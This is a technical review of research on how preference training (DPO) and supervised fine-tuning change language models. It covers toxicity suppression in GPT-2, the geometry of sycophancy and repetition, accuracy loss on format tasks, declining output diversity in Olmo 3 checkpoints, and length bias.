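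For each preference pair, GPT-2 continued a sentence from Wikipedia. Its ordinary continuation was the chosen answer, and a continuation steered towards toxicity was the rejected one. DPO lowered the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors were almost identical before and after training. The toxic neurons were less active because the hidden vector that reached them had changed and now matched their keys less well.

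Many tiny changes in earlier layers produced this offset. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. DPO had moved many value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset. Multiplying these changes by small negative activations reversed their direction, so together they produced the offset away from the toxic neurons.

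Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model's fluency on ordinary text stayed the same. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the capacity for toxic text without removing it.

The experiment shows that the toxic neurons still worked, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active, since amplifying those neurons would probably make any version of the model more toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). When they changed only the toxic neurons in each pre-trained model, setting them to their activations after DPO, they reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the reduction came from small shifts in activation across all the neurons. On this account, the model still keeps its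 capacity to produce toxic text.

The data may have favoured a bypass because GPT-2 had written the chosen answers itself, picking its most likely token at each step. It therefore had almost nothing to learn from them except to avoid the rejected answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the changes small and that ordinary fine-tuning might make larger, more localised ones. However, they had no SFT run for comparison, and the DPO loss contains no separate KL term. Small training steps could also have kept the changes small.

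### A direct comparison of SFT and DPO inside the model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO, starting each from the same pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B model. They studied two faults, getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever the user believes. With each method, they trained one version of the model to show more of the fault and another to show less.

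Their analysis starts with a classifier that picks out a few dozen neurons whose activity predicts the fault. They then find the few directions in which those neurons vary most when the fault occurs. These directions span a subspace, which they call a chart. If $U_a$ and $U_b$ are matrices whose columns are $r$ perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such charts, their overlap is

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\|U_a^\top U_b\|_F^2$$

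The overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the charts, and it equals 1 when the charts coincide. Two planes that share a line and are tilted 60 degrees apart have angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so their overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

Wang and colleagues say that training "rewrites" a behaviour if it moves the chart, and "reweights" it if the chart stays in place and training changes only how often the model enters that region or how strongly it responds to it. Averaged over the four runs of each kind, the overlap with the original chart was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite and that DPO mainly reweights.

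The paper's behaviour scores suggest a less interesting reason for the difference. The table compares the average angle in the original chart with the effect on behaviour. Each gap in behaviour is the score of the model trained to show more of the fault minus the score of the model trained to show less. The paper reports two scores for each fault.

| Training | Average angle | Gap in sycophancy | Gap in repetition |
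|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.1° | 0.44 and 0.32 | 0.05 and 0.35 |
| DPO | 7.6° | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.03 and −0.03 |
| SFT, then DPO | 32.8° | 0.46 and 0.46 | 0.37 and 0.38 |

Training the pre-trained model with DPO in opposite directions gave nearly the same scores, so DPO had almost no effect on its behaviour. It is therefore not surprising that the chart stayed where it was. DPO did change behaviour when applied after SFT, and in all four cases the chart ended up further from the original than after SFT alone. A fair test would compare SFT and DPO runs that changed behaviour by the same amount.

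"Rewriting" may also overstate what SFT did. Wang and colleagues found that after SFT, the original chart still separated faulty from normal answers 81% to 97% as well as each trained model's own chart. The evidence that DPO reweights is also indirect, because their measures of how often the model enters the region and how strongly it responds varied from one condition to another. The controlled runs cover only one pre-trained model.

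### Suppression and its side effects

If training mainly suppresses rejected answers, the margin should grow because those answers lose probability, while the chosen ones gain little. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a November 2026 study by independent researcher Ye Yuan, measured this in Qwen3.5-4B. After two pilot runs, Yuan fixed the main analysis in advance and then reported eight runs with different random seeds. The loss added an SFT term on the chosen answers, weighted at 0.5, to a DPO term with log-ratios divided by answer length.

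The training data were 549 preference pairs about company filings. About two-thirds favoured a full analytical answer of around 200 words over a shortened version without its figures and dates. The rest favoured calling the right software tool over the wrong one. Yuan then tested three tasks that require an exact format: extraction (pulling three facts out of a passage), JSON (writing a tool call) and routing (replying with one of five labels). The last column of the table gives the average change in log-probability per token of the correct answer.

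| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −1.47 |

Extraction met Yuan's preset standard for no meaningful change, a difference of less than five points either way. The JSON task narrowly failed it. Routing got worse with every seed, ending at 49% to 77% accuracy. Some errors were invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These peaked at about a fifth of answers midway through training and then fell by half, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising.

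The scoring method affected the measured results nearly as much as the training did. Midway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 62% under exact matching because the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accuracy was 99% with a scorer that accepted both.

At least 96% of the margin came from the rejected answers at every checkpoint. By the end, their log-probability had fallen by 14.2 per token, while that of the chosen answers had risen by 0.05. (These figures are for the compressed weights used in training. With the model's full-precision weights, the margin was less than half as large.)

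This is weaker evidence for suppression than it sounds, because a margin that large could hardly have arisen without a fall in the log-probabilities of the rejected answers. Those can fall without limit, but no log-probability can rise above zero. If the SFT model's loss on the chosen answers was 1 per token, their log-probability could rise by at most 1 per token, or about 7% of the margin that training produced.

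The margin also doesn't show which part of the loss contributed most to the training updates. Both terms use per-token averages here, so their coefficients are comparable. With β = 0.5, DPO starts with a coefficient of 0.25 on each answer, and the SFT term has a coefficient of 0.5 on the chosen answer. At a margin of 7, DPO's coefficient has dropped to about 0.0005, a thousandth of the SFT term's. On the pairs the model has learned, late training is therefore almost entirely imitation of the chosen answers, most of which are long prose.

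That leaves several possible causes for the damage to routing. Suppressing the rejected answers may have disturbed other short outputs, as the squeezing effect would suggest. Or the SFT term may have drawn the model towards prose and away from bare labels. The study had no run without the SFT term, as Yuan acknowledges, so it can't distinguish these causes or show whether the term protected extraction. The preference data could be responsible under either loss, because no pair contained a routing label and most rewarded length.

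In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues also tested a method that uses no chosen answers and only lowers the probability of unwanted ones. Its updates moved two small Llama models steadily towards their final answers throughout training. Suppression can therefore steer a model on its own, but in DPO, as described earlier, the push towards chosen answers accounted for most of the steering on prompts like those in training.

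### Variety in released checkpoints

The probability that training takes away from rejected answers can spread over many other answers or concentrate on a few. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the diversity of answers from the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, used a model to turn them into vectors, and computed the average distance in meaning between them. A score near 0 means that all 16 answers have nearly the same meaning.

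Olmo 3 has two main versions, Think and Instruct, and both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its SFT data come from two teacher models. Instruct answers directly, and its SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and uses data from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before scoring, so the figures cover only final answers.

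| Task | Pre-trained | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.282 | 0.083 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.096 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.276 | 0.225 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.105 | 0.141 |

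Across 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the pre-trained model's variety during SFT and another 4% during DPO. Instruct lost 38% during SFT and a further 23% during DPO. The claim that DPO is what makes models repetitive fits Instruct's summaries but not Think's.

The Instruct SFT stage is the best evidence that the loss alone doesn't determine the outcome. It raised the variety of the model's answers from 38% of the original level to 62%. It used the same likelihood loss that had narrowed the answers when the demonstrations came from two teachers, but its demonstrations came from more varied sources.

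The comparison is harder to interpret for DPO. DPO reduced variety more in Instruct, which started with more variety to lose, but Instruct's preference data also differed from Think's because it included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's DPO gradients were small because both answers in each pair were already close to what the model would write. That is doubtful, because DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training and other models had written many of the answers. Think may have had little variety left. Nobody trained the two SFT checkpoints on identical pairs, which would have separated the effect of the starting point from that of the data.

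On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that when only correct answers are counted, 83% of the decline remains for instruction-following and around 60% for maths, but less than 10% on one of the two programming tests. Judges preferred the trained models' stories to the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike. The stories' vocabulary meanwhile became more varied, so a measure that only counts distinct words would have missed their growing similarity.

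When a model's answers become less varied, developers gain less from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this method raises the pre-trained model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raises the final Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because that model is already right 93% of the time and partly because its 16 sampled answers are nearly the same.

### Length

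Karouzos and colleagues found that differences in answer length don't explain their ranking of the checkpoints by variety. But preference training often changes answer length too, and both the data and the loss contribute to that change.

Preference data contribute to longer outputs when the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones. The CPO translation pairs had this bias, and a model trained on them produced longer translations. A length difference can lower the standard DPO loss because the loss adds up log-ratios over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 in both chosen and rejected answers. A chosen answer of 200 tokens gains 10 and a rejected one of 100 tokens gains 5, so the margin grows even though the model has learned nothing about quality. Yuan therefore divided each answer's log-ratio by its length.

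The loss also affects answer length when the data stay the same. In the experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan, lowering β on a fixed set of pairs made answers longer as the end-of-sequence token became less likely. Dividing by length removes the advantage extra tokens give in the margin, but not a preference for longer answers in the data. In Yuan's pairs, the longer answers were also the ones that kept their figures and dates, so a model trained on them could learn to be more informative, to write more, or both.
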